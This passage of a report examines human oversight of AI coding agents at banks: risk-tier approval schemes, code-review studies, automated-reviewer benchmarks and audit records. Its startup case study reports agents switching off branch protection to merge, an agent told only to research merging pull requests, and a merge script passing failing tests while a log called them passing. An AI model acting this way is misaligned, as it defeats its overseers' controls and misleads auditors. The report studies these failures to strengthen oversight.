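5. If confidence in the ratings is below a set threshold, it goes to tier 1.
6. If the code is connected to a strategic function, it goes to tier 1 when the connection is one step long and tier 2 when it is longer.
7. Otherwise, it goes to tier 3.

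Kang applies the scheme to a fictional bank. Three of his examples show how it works:

| Task | Regulatory impact | Customer proximity | Reversibility | Data | Rule that decides | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Change the threshold for approving credit | Strategic | Direct | Irreversible | Personal | 1 | 1 |
| Change the transfer screen in the mobile app | Non-strategic | Direct | Full | Business | 2 | 2 |
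| Add a field to an internal log | Non-strategic | Internal | Full | Public | 7 | 3 |

The change to the credit threshold counts as irreversible because, although an engineer could restore the old number in a minute, the bank may already have refused loans to people who should have had them. The change to the mobile app does no lasting harm if the bank rolls it back, but customers see it, so a person must approve the release. The log field affects neither customers nor a strategic function, so nobody has to approve it.

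A date filter also goes to tier 2, where the scheme doesn't require anyone to approve the plan, so the wrong date could get as far as code review. The four ratings mostly measure how much harm a mistake could do, and none measures how likely the agent is to misunderstand the request. A bank could add a rule that sends any unclear request back to a person before the agent starts, whatever its tier.

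### Two faults in the order of the rules

Kang claims that the rules assign every task exactly one tier, which is true because rule 7 covers any task the other rules miss. He also claims that raising any of the four risk ratings never leads to a looser tier, and that the scheme is "fail-safe", so a task of uncertain classification goes to tier 1. Both of these claims are false for the rules as he published them.

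A change to the transfer screen might also affect which transfers customers can submit. If the software that rates the task can't tell whether this counts as approving transfers, a strategic function, it rates the task non-strategic with low confidence. Rule 5 is meant for this situation, but it is never applied because rule 2 has already sent the task to tier 2 for affecting customers directly. As a result, nobody has to approve the plan, even though the change may involve payment approval.

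The other fault is that connected code can receive less oversight when it becomes riskier. For example, an internal program might calculate a customer's monthly income and pass it to the bank's credit-approval system. The program is one step from a strategic function, so rule 6 puts a change to it in tier 1. If the bank then shows the same calculation to customers in its app, the code affects them directly and its risk rises. But rule 2 now applies first and puts the change in tier 2, which has less oversight.

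Kang's argument for the second property relies on the rules running from the strictest tier to the loosest. They don't, because rules 5 and 6 can assign tier 1 but come after three rules that assign tier 2. The repair is to move both of them up, directly after rule 1:

| Task | Tier in the published order | Tier with rules 5 and 6 moved up |
|---|---:|---:|
| Affects customers directly, uncertain rating | 2 | 1 |
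| Internal, one step from a strategic function | 1 | 1 |
| The same task after it becomes customer-facing | 2 | 1 |

With the new order, a task goes to tier 1 if it is strategic, uncertain or one step from a strategic function, regardless of its ratings for customer proximity, reversibility and data sensitivity. If confidence and connections stay the same, raising one of those three ratings can therefore only leave the task where it is or move it from tier 3 to tier 2, which restores both properties.

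The new order leaves another gap. Suppose an agent adds customers' account numbers to an internal log, and other systems copy the log before anyone notices. The data are personal and the bank can't undo the leak, but rules 3 and 4 apply only to tasks that affect customers indirectly. If the rating software classifies the task as internal with high confidence and finds no connection to a strategic function, the task goes to tier 3 with no human approval. Yet Kang describes tier 3 as being only for tasks that are low-risk in every dimension. A rule that sends all irreversible changes and all tasks involving personal data to at least tier 2 would bring the scheme into line with that description.

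Kang acknowledges that no order of rules can help when the ratings are wrong and the software assigns them high confidence. He recommends first running the classification without acting on it and comparing the results with people's judgement. A bank that did this might also have found the faults in the order of the rules.

### What the scheme would cost in speed

Kang estimates that a bank using the tiers would keep about 91 per cent of the speed that agents reach without them. He assumes that 70 per cent of tasks fall in tier 3 and keep 98 per cent of their speed, 20 per cent fall in tier 2 and keep 85 per cent, and 10 per cent fall in tier 1 and keep 55 per cent:

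0.70 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.686 + 0.170 + 0.055 = 0.911

The arithmetic is correct, but every input is an assumption, and Kang has no data from any firm that has used the scheme. His range of 84 to 97 per cent comes from two more sets of assumptions. A team that works mainly on customer-facing and credit systems would have a very different mix of tasks. If 30 per cent were in tier 3, 40 per cent in tier 2 and 30 per cent in tier 1, the same formula would give 80 per cent.

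The formula also slightly overstates the team's speed. A task that runs at 55 per cent of normal speed takes about 1.8 times as long, and the team's total time is the sum of its task times. If the tasks would otherwise take equally long, dividing each share of tasks by its speed gives 1.13 times the original total time, so the team keeps 88 per cent of its speed.

If correcting the order of the rules moved 5 per cent of all tasks from tier 2 to tier 1, Kang's estimate would fall only from 91.1 to 89.6 per cent on his own assumptions. That reduction seems worth accepting to have someone look at the plan when the bank isn't sure what a change affects.

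Approval fatigue could damage the scheme more than the delay. To detect it, Kang suggests tracking how long approvers spend on each review and how often they change something. But his conditions for moving a type of task to a looser tier include a rejection rate below 5 per cent, which approvers who click through everything would easily meet. Claude Code users would already meet it, since they reject 3 per cent of single actions.

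He also requires at least 20 clean releases in a row, no anomalies and the agreement of the bank's compliance staff. Twenty clean releases are weak evidence, because a type of change that fails once in every 20 releases, about three times the average rate that the FCA found, still has a 36 per cent chance of achieving them. A bank could learn more by occasionally planting a known fault in a change, making sure the fault can't reach customers, and counting how often the approvers find it.

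## What happens to code review when agents write most of the code

Kang's tiers leave ordinary code review in place, so a bank that adopts them still needs people with time to read what its agents submit. Agents write pull requests much faster than people do, and a firm that buys agents doesn't get more reviewers with them.

Banks have published very little about how agent-written code affects their code reviews. The best measurements come from a software company that opened its records to researchers. Studies of open-source projects show whether the same thing happens elsewhere, and benchmarks give some idea of how well AI systems can review code.

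### A company told to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed the engineering staff, asking them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what followed, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs showing who used Cursor and Claude Code, and when.

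The researchers don't name the company, which sells customer-support software to other businesses. It supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, and none of the researchers works there, so the study is more independent than Zafin's study of its own code. Conditions at the company were unusually favourable. It didn't limit developers' spending on AI tools and had many new repositories, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what other firms might see.

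The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month from January to April 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

Developers don't seem to have split the same work into smaller pieces, which is one way to meet a target like this. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 per cent. New features and bug fixes also made up a larger share of the work. However, AI-written code can be wordy, and the researchers could not measure how much the extra lines accomplished.

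### How much of the rise came from AI

Early adopters of the AI tools submitted far more pull requests than their colleagues before they had the tools, so comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. He et al. instead measured how each developer's output changed after they first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This is a difference-in-differences design.

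Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 28 after adopting AI, a rise of 40 per cent. If her colleagues went from 20 to 22 over the same period without changing their tools, she would probably have reached 22 without AI. Under this method, the estimated effect of AI is therefore the rise from 22 to 28, or 27 per cent.

This is only right if her output would otherwise have followed her colleagues'. There is fairly good evidence for that, since adopters' output was flat relative to the comparison group in the months before they started. But developers chose when to adopt, so someone who began using AI in March may also have decided that month to work harder, which a comparison with colleagues would not reveal.

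The estimates also vary with the statistical method:

| Method | Estimated average rise after adoption |
|---|---:|
| Before and after, with one adjustment for the period after the target | 42% |
| The same, using only developers who adopted AI at some point | 45% |
| Before and after, with an adjustment for each calendar month | 22% |
| Comparison only with developers who had not yet adopted (Callaway–Sant'Anna) | 18%, not significant |
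| Comparison only with developers who had not yet adopted (Borusyak) | 14%, borderline |

The estimates differ because output rose steeply in early 2026 among the company's adopters and non-adopters alike. The last two methods treat that rise as a general trend over time, while the first two count much of it as an effect of AI. He and colleagues argue that the lowest estimates understate an effect that grows with practice. The data offer some support for this, as the estimated effect rose from about 1.5 times a developer's earlier output at three months after adoption to about 2 times at nine months.

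The comparison group also appears to have included some AI users. Of the 113 developers whom the logs showed as never using AI, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. When the researchers counted these 36 as adopters, their first estimate rose from 42 to 51 per cent.

The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI, at the level of use in April 2026, multiplied output by 1.46. This combines a jump of about 12 per cent when a developer starts using AI with a larger, gradual gain. The gradual gain is less certain because productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code, and because the models improved during the same months. When the researchers tested for the effect of an invented model release in August 2025, they found one as large as for the real releases, so they could not separate the effect of better models from that of more practice.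 It is fairly safe to conclude that AI increased output at this company, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

### Who reviewed the extra pull requests

The review figures are counts, so they don't depend on those estimates. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because it had more active developers and each produced more. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

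The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with an automated review, in which an AI system reads the change and comments on it, rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. He and colleagues also found that human reviews with a written comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent of pull requests, while silent approvals, in which the reviewer writes nothing, stayed at around 50 per cent.

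Percentages hide how much the total grew. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, the company had 310 in April 2026:

| | Earlier period | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Automated review (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed therefore rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The company's reviewers couldn't keep up, although they reviewed 211 pull requests for every 89 they had reviewed before and wrote comments on 65 instead of 39.

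This arithmetic assumes that the review percentages start from the same period as the volume. He and colleagues measure the growth in volume from January to April 2025 but give no date for the starting figures of 89, 39 and 19 per cent. The assumption looks roughly right. In the table, commented reviews grew 1.7 times and silent approvals 2.9 times. With 1.5 times as many reviewers, each person would have written about 1.1 times as many commented reviews and given 1.9 times as many silent approvals. The researchers separately report that the median reviewer's commented reviews stayed flat, at about three a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. A somewhat different starting point would change the result little. If people had reviewed 85 per cent of pull requests in early 2025, the number without human review would have risen from 15 to 99.

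A reviewer who approves a date filter without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. But pull requests were getting longer, so reviewers should have had more to comment on. Review times and planted faults could help a bank tell careful silent approvals from careless ones, just as they could reveal approval fatigue under Kang's tiers.

The people who did review in depth became a bottleneck. Before volume rose sharply, nine out of ten merged pull requests with a commented human review were merged within about 63 hours of their first commit. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more pull requests were merged without a commented human review. Late in the study, the company began to allow some changes to be merged after AI review and automatic approval.

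A bank may not be able to rely on automated approvals, because whether they can satisfy the separation of duties is a legal question. If a bank required a human reviewer for every pull request under the same conditions, each reviewer would have to handle 2.3 times as many pull requests as before.

### Whether quality suffered

The decline in human review did not produce an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged went from 91 per cent to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly.

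In the same study, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository in the week after merging an AI-written pull request than after merging other code. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests that they were busier in general rather than fixing bugs the AI had introduced.

These are weak tests of quality, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality once the approval process has become more lenient. A revert happens only when someone notices a fault and decides to remove the whole change. If the date filter used the booking date, customers might take months to notice, and an engineer would then probably correct one line instead of removing the filter. The study has no data on outages or other incidents, undiscovered faults, or how hard the code will be to change in two years.

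At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. The faster growth in bug fixes could be a warning sign if developers were repairing new bugs, but it would be good news if they were working through a backlog of old ones. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

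Better evidence on faults comes from open-source projects. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most differences were not statistically significant. But agents mostly got repetitive, well-defined tasks, and the study covered only pull requests that maintainers had accepted. The result doesn't show that agents would do as well on a bank's hardest changes, or without review.

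Even if the number of faults per change stays the same, a firm that merges three times as many changes will have three times as many faults to repair.

### Less to gain in older code

Adopting AI raised a developer's output by an estimated 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12 per cent and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups was significant.

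AI may still have affected the older code. The reported significance level implies that the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of almost 30 per cent, and perhaps a wider range. Age may not be the cause of the difference between older and newer repositories, because the newer ones also use more modern programming languages, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two factors.

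Still, the result should lower a bank's expectations. This company's oldest code dates from 2012 and its codebase is about 6.5 million lines. MUFG's core banking system is about 25 years older and more than 20 times as large. A bank that accepts less human review in return for faster development may see most of the speedup in its mobile apps. If it relaxes review everywhere, it takes on more risk in its old systems for a much smaller benefit.

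### How people review agents' work in open-source projects

Findings from open-source projects are less consistent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had submitted to projects on GitHub. Sixty-one per cent had no review. AI systems alone reviewed 59 per cent of the rest, people alone reviewed 10 per cent, and both reviewed 31 per cent. People therefore reviewed about 16 per cent of the total.

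These projects vary enormously, and some may rarely review anything, so a fairer comparison uses only repositories with pull requests from both agents and people. In those repositories, a person took part in reviewing 30 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 31 per cent of the human ones, calculated from Duma and colleagues' published counts. The type of review differed more. About 26 per cent of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2 per cent on human pull requests. A firm that measures scrutiny by counting comments would include these instructions in its count.

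Reviewers may also become less careful as they get used to agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests over about seven months, 11,429 reviews in all. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects did not rise over those months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

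The agents may have improved, in which case reviewers were right to approve more. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out. They think habituation is more likely because the people whose approvals rose also tended to comment less, though better code would also need fewer comments. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found rising approvals but did not find the shift towards low-effort comments that the habituation theory predicts.

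*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of agent-written pull requests became more common in open-source projects. More than half of those merged in mid-2025 had no human review, but by early 2026 this had fallen to about 14 per cent, the same as for human pull requests. Projects seem to have trusted agents too readily at first and then begun to treat them like other contributors. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review declined over much the same period, perhaps partly because the company had a target that rewarded merged pull requests.

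Agarwal and colleagues also warn that such results can reverse depending on whether the researcher counts a developer's approval of a change she requested from an agent as an independent review or as the author checking her own work. In 40 per cent of agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the person who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5 per cent. Under a bank's separation of duties, such an approval shouldn't count as independent.

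Firms can also reduce the work each review takes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that they did not reject pull requests just because AI had written them. They were willing to put effort into reviewing a change if it was small, came with a reason and evidence of testing, and had a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. Without these, the reviewer has to work out the purpose of the change before judging it. A bank could require an engineer to make sure these conditions are met before an agent's pull request enters the queue.

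### The argument for ending human review

Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that firms should stop trying to save mandatory human review. He says other agents should review agents' code, and people should step in only when the reviewing agent is uncertain or the change is high-risk.

He starts with the purposes of code review: finding faults, enforcing conventions, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of how its code is changing. He claims that agents can now serve all of these at lower cost. He also argues that having people review agents' code is a dead end. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines with a subtle error in them, and a tired reviewer will approve them because they look right and the tests pass. As agents write faster, the queue grows and each review is worth less. He adds that developers at large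 organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on review, and that code authors often wait more than a day for a response.

The software company's measurements fit his prediction about the queue well, but they don't show that agents are good substitutes. A firm whose reviewers can't keep up could also submit fewer pull requests or move engineers from writing to reviewing.

Much of Monperrus's evidence for agents' ability comes from a benchmark in which they repair reported bugs, but a reviewer isn't told that there is a bug to find. His claim about knowledge is also weaker than it sounds, because even if an agent clearly explains every change, the team learns from the explanations only if people read them.

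He would keep human approval for new architecture and for "regulated code paths where a named human must bear legal accountability". At a bank, that exception could cover much of the code. His proposal is then less radical than its title suggests, and it resembles Kang's tiers, in which agents review code in the loosest tier. The proposal still depends on how many faults the reviewing agents miss.

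### How many bugs automated reviewers find

The most useful test so far is in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* by Yang, He and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, which sells the review tool they used. They collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and gave that pull request to a reviewing agent without telling it a bug existed. The agent succeeded if the known bug was among its five most serious findings.

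The public part of the test has 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the merge, and the other half had slipped through. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, took about ten minutes per pull request and cost $2.97:

| Share of bugs found | Caught by people before merge | Missed by people before merge | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human reviewers | 100% | 0% | 50% |
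| Best agent | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Both together | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The agent found almost two-thirds of the bugs that people had missed. Results are improving quickly. A model released in February 2026, five months before Claude Opus 5, found 47.7 per cent.

The comparison with people is less informative, because human reviewers score 50 per cent only as a result of Yang and colleagues choosing equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed. A project with more careful reviewers would have a different balance of caught and missed bugs. The test also excludes bugs that nobody has found yet, so the true share that both people and agents miss could be higher than 18 per cent.

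The combined figure also assumes that people would find the same bugs when working with an agent, but a controlled experiment cited by Yang and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. Expert developers who received AI-written reviews found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI's comments drew their attention to particular places in the code. A bank might get better results if a person reviewed the change before seeing the agent's findings.

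The 800 further bugs from two very large private repositories at one company may be the more relevant part of the test for a bank. Agents did up to 25.5 per cent worse on these than on the open-source bugs. A reviewer could see 46 per cent of the open-source bugs in the changed lines alone, but only 23 per cent of the private ones. Finding the rest required knowing the project, looking at other files or running the program. The smaller share of bugs visible in the changed lines accounts for about a fifth of the agents' drop in performance. Much of the remainder may be due to specialised knowledge that the models had never encountered in training, and a bank's ledger would involve a lot of such knowledge.

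Agents also did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed several kinds of file, and on pull requests that were themselves bug fixes. The weakness on bug fixes is a concern because they grew so quickly at the company that He and colleagues studied. Yang and colleagues suspect that the agent focuses on whether the fix works and misses what else it breaks. In some cases, agents relied on a misleading description of the change. People were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at finding severe bugs.

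The test doesn't count false alarms. The best agent reported about six findings per pull request, and nobody checked how many of the others were real. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) documents that LLMs tend to criticise correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. This is a problem because Yang and colleagues got their cheapest improvement in bug detection from prompts that urged the agent to explore more. If engineers have to read five bad warnings for each good one, they will probably start to ignore them all.

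### Errors that author and reviewer share

A second reviewer is most valuable when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 28 per cent of bugs, as the best agent did, only about 8 per cent will get past both if their misses are unrelated, but the second review adds nothing if they miss exactly the same bugs. A reviewer also adds less when it overlooks the same mistakes as the code's author. Monperrus acknowledges this risk and recommends several independent agents, perhaps built on different models.

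However, different models' errors are not fully independent. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes a study in which Kim and colleagues analysed the answers of more than 350 language models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. With three wrong answers to choose from, chance would produce about 33 per cent. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

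Song's own experiment planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work written by Claude, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7 per cent of the errors between them, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixture. This is a small study by one person, who discarded some of his data because he couldn't confirm where they came from.

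A larger effect appears in Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. They had two models write solutions to 116 programming-competition problems. A reviewing model then read each solution, without running it, and submitted either the original or a corrected version. The table gives the share of final programs that passed the hidden tests:

| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | Codex GPT-5.5 reviews |
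|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude gained nothing from reviewing its own work, because it fixed three programs and broke three others. One would expect this if author and reviewer share their errors. But Codex improved its own work a good deal when it reviewed it, and made Claude's work worse, repairing three programs and breaking 13 that had been correct. The reviewer's skill seems to have mattered at least as much as its independence. A firm that lets a reviewing agent edit code should therefore rerun all the tests afterwards.

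Unlike competition problems, requests inside a bank often lack a complete and precise description, so even models from different companies can make the same wrong assumption. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer needs something outside the models to check against, such as human-written requirements. It cites an industrial trial in which developers adopted far more of an AI reviewer's suggestions when the reviewer worked from human-written specifications. It also concedes that none of the studies it cites directly measured the errors that an AI author and an AI reviewer share without such an outside check.

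Another difficulty with Monperrus's proposal is that the reviewing agent must recognize when to call a person. If it misreads the request in the same way as the code's author, it has no reason to flag the change as uncertain. Monperrus accepts that a model may silently approve a change where a doubtful human would speak up. Yang and colleagues did not test whether agents expressed doubt about the pull requests in which they missed bugs.

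A bank could use its own records to find out which code changes still need human review. Yang and colleagues advise firms to build their own version of the test from internal repositories, and a large bank has years of confirmed bugs to use. It could ask the reviewing agent for a confidence rating on each old pull request, then count how often the agent missed a bug and was confident that the change was safe. If that were rare for changes to app screens and common for changes to the ledger, the bank would still need people to read the ledger changes.

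## Who is accountable: records of approval and supervisors' rules

An engineer at a bank asks an agent to write a date filter. The agent writes it and opens a pull request under her account. She reads the code, finds nothing wrong and approves it.

Only one person has checked this change. She didn't write the code, so she may well catch a slip by the agent. But if she misunderstood the request and told the agent to use the booking date, she will probably review the code with the same misunderstanding. Separation of duties is also meant to prevent fraud. An engineer who asked an agent to send a penny from each payment to her own account could approve that change herself.

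What an auditor sees later depends on whose accounts the agents used:

| Arrangement | Accounts on the record | People who certainly checked the code | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---:|---|
| The agent uses the engineer's account, and she approves | Hers, twice | 1 | One party |
| The agent has its own account, and she approves | The agent's and hers | 1 | Two parties |
| Her agent uses her account, and a colleague's agent approves through his | Hers and his | 0 | Two people |

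The first arrangement is the easiest to catch, because a repository that requires approval from an account other than the author's will block the merge. Giving the agent a separate identity makes it easier to contain but weakens this check, unless the bank also records who requested the change and does not count that person's approval. GitHub has such a rule for its own coding agent, but a bank that uses another agent may have to create one. The third arrangement is the hardest to detect, because nothing on the record looks unusual.

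### Merge records at a fintech startup

The best evidence on that third arrangement comes from *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026). Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup whose software reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for lenders. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of a service company's controls. It planned to demonstrate its control over changes by showing the auditor that an account other than the author's had approved each change.

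The engineering team consisted of Manji and two engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, mostly through his own GitHub account, and no agent had its own GitHub identity. One session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another ran the merges.

The study covers all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji linked 657 of them to agents, some through explicit markers and others by inference. For each merge, he used GitHub's records to check whether someone other than the author had approved the exact version merged, and whether the required tests had passed on that version before the merge. This check doesn't rely on GitHub having enforced the rules, so it can find merges that got past them.

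He then searched the saved transcripts of agent sessions for commands that submitted approvals or merges, and matched them to GitHub's records by time. When he checked 30 of these matches by hand, he found one error. The results below leave out pull requests by a bot that updates software libraries:

| Period and destination | Merges | Met both conditions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
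| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| From 3 October, into the main code | 263 | 263 |
| From 3 October, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

All 263 merges into the main code from 3 October therefore had a recorded approval. But for 71 of them, or 27 per cent, the only approval came from Manji's account, and an agent session had submitted it. In 57 of those 71, the pull request also carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on the code.

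Manji decided some of the 71 changes himself and a session passed on his decision, while he left others to the session to decide. He kept no record of which were which, so he can't say how many he decided himself. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached production, where he would expect an auditor to examine them.

The other 192 merges had approvals from the engineers' accounts, but Manji didn't have the transcripts from their machines. One engineer told him that review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided what to post. This is a real human decision, but it involves less scrutiny than reading every line.

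Written comments are weaker evidence of care when an agent can draft them. On 14 October one engineer approved eight related pull requests in ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. A study that counted approvals without comments would have classed all eight as commented reviews. Nobody can tell from the record how closely the engineer read the code or how much of the text an agent had drafted.

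### Where the startup's controls failed

Manji's user account could change the repository's protection settings, so any agent using it could do the same. On 29 September, a script run by an agent set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Over the next two days, agents repeatedly suspended enforcement for single merges as part of a recorded emergency change. Manji treats these as deliberate exceptions, but they show that the approval rule offers little protection when the agent subject to it can switch it off.

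Written instructions were no more reliable here than in the sandboxing cases. In August, an agent that had been told only to research and report merged two pull requests. Over about two and a half weeks, the team wrote 45 corrections to its agents' behaviour, 35 of which existed only as text.

On 1 October, while enforcement was off, the merge script checked a summary status instead of the required test and merged four pull requests that had not passed. The change log, which agents had helped to write, listed them as passing. GitHub's own test records were correct.

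The engineer gave two other approvals, both for agent-built changes, on the condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix. The engineer should have requested changes and approved only after the fix.

The agents could also merge changes before the latest version had been approved or tested. The eight pull requests of 14 October formed a stack, in which each change builds on the one below. An agent merged the upper seven into working branches in 58 seconds. For six of them, the approval applied to an earlier version and the tests on the new version had not started. The tests later passed, and an engineer approved the combined change before it joined the main code. Nobody broke the company's rules, which covered only the main code and production.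 But GitHub's history attributes all seven merges to Manji rather than to the agent.

The study is limited because it covers only one three-person team and was written by the man who directed the agents and manages the two engineers he surveyed. Claude helped with the analysis and writing, the strictest period lasted only two weeks, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. The 27 per cent figure does not indicate the rate at a bank, which would normally have more reviewers and let fewer people control its settings. However, the problem can arise wherever an agent uses a person's login.

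### An automated reviewer whose approval counts

According to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), GitHub's AI code reviewer can submit approvals under its own name that count towards the number a repository requires. GitHub announced the feature on 1 September as a public preview. It is off by default, and administrators can disable it for a whole firm or limit it to certain files. A new commit cancels the approval, as it would a person's.

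Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended the reviewer to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. With both features on, a repository that requires one approval could apparently merge a change that GitHub's agent wrote and GitHub's reviewer approved, without any person reading it. A bank could allow this for documentation and still require a person to approve changes to the payments folder.

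This arrangement is more transparent than an agent using a person's account, because an auditor can see that software gave the approval. But it doesn't mean that two independent parties checked the change. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, argues that a fresh AI review may reduce bias but can't establish organisational independence. That independence depends on who controls the reviewer. If one engineer writes the instructions for both agents, she influences both sides of the approval, even if the agents run on different models and make different mistakes.

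### What a sufficient record contains

To reconstruct an agent's change a year later, a bank needs more than the name of the account that approved it. For the date filter, a sufficient record would look like this:

| Item | Example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The ticket, its author and the instruction to use the payment date | Whether the agent built what the bank wanted |
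| The agent and model version | The agent's identity, the session, the exact model and the instruction file in use | Which other changes may have the same fault |
| The actions taken | Files changed, commands run, access requested and refused | Whether the agent did harm that left no trace in the code |
| The test results | Which tests ran on the final version, and when | Whether that version had passed before the merge |
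| The human approver | A named person using a login that no agent can use | Whether someone with authority made the decision |
| The reason | "Checked payments from the afternoon of 31 March and old payments with no booking date" | What the approver examined |

Kang requires more detailed records when the risk is higher. His strictest tier requires the reviewer's identity, the times of the review, the reasons for the decision, any changes to the agent's plan and a signed authorisation for the release. His loosest tier does not require a reviewer's name because nobody has to approve the change.

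Koch adds that each piece of evidence should apply only to the exact version it describes. If an engineer approves the date filter on Tuesday and the agent edits it on Wednesday, Tuesday's approval no longer counts. He would also limit what each type of evidence can prove. A unit test, which checks a small part of a program, can show that the filter includes 31 March but not that a person with authority accepted it. Under his scheme, a system would check everything again just before the merge. The scheme is a design, and Koch doesn't claim to have shown that it works better in production.

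An approval record is not independent evidence of a human decision if the agent can write it. Manji therefore recommends giving agents separate identities and requiring approval from someone on a list of people only. The list is necessary because, on GitHub, the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. His team had not yet tried this arrangement, and its agents were still using his account three days after the study period ended.

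The reason recorded for an approval may be the hardest part of the record to trust. An agent can write a convincing one in seconds, and an engineer who has to explain every approval will soon paste in the same sentence each time. It would make more sense to require reasons in the reviewer's own words only for riskier changes. A bank could also occasionally ask a reviewer what she checked herself and what she left to the tests or the agents.

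The bank must also keep the record long enough. Claude Code deleted its session transcripts after about 30 days, so Manji had none from before 14 September. If a bank relied on those files, an auditor who looked in December at a change made in March might find the approval but no record of how the agent produced the code.

### Who answers for a fault

Deutsche Bank's developers are responsible for the code they commit, according to PYMNTS. This rule is easy to apply when a developer has read a suggestion and chosen to submit it. If an agent commits code itself, at one person's request and with another's approval, the bank would have to decide whether the requester, the approver or both are responsible.

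A rule like Deutsche Bank's settles responsibility only within the bank. Customers and supervisors will still hold the bank responsible, and it may recover little from the supplier. Standard terms for AI services generally leave business customers to check the output, and often cap the supplier's liability at roughly a year's fees. Suppose a bank pays $3 million a year for an agent, and a fault in the agent's code costs the bank $50 million. With that cap, the bank could recover at most $3 million, and only if it could show that the supplier was liable. Many suppliers promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over generated material, but that promise doesn't cover errors such as a faulty interest calculation.

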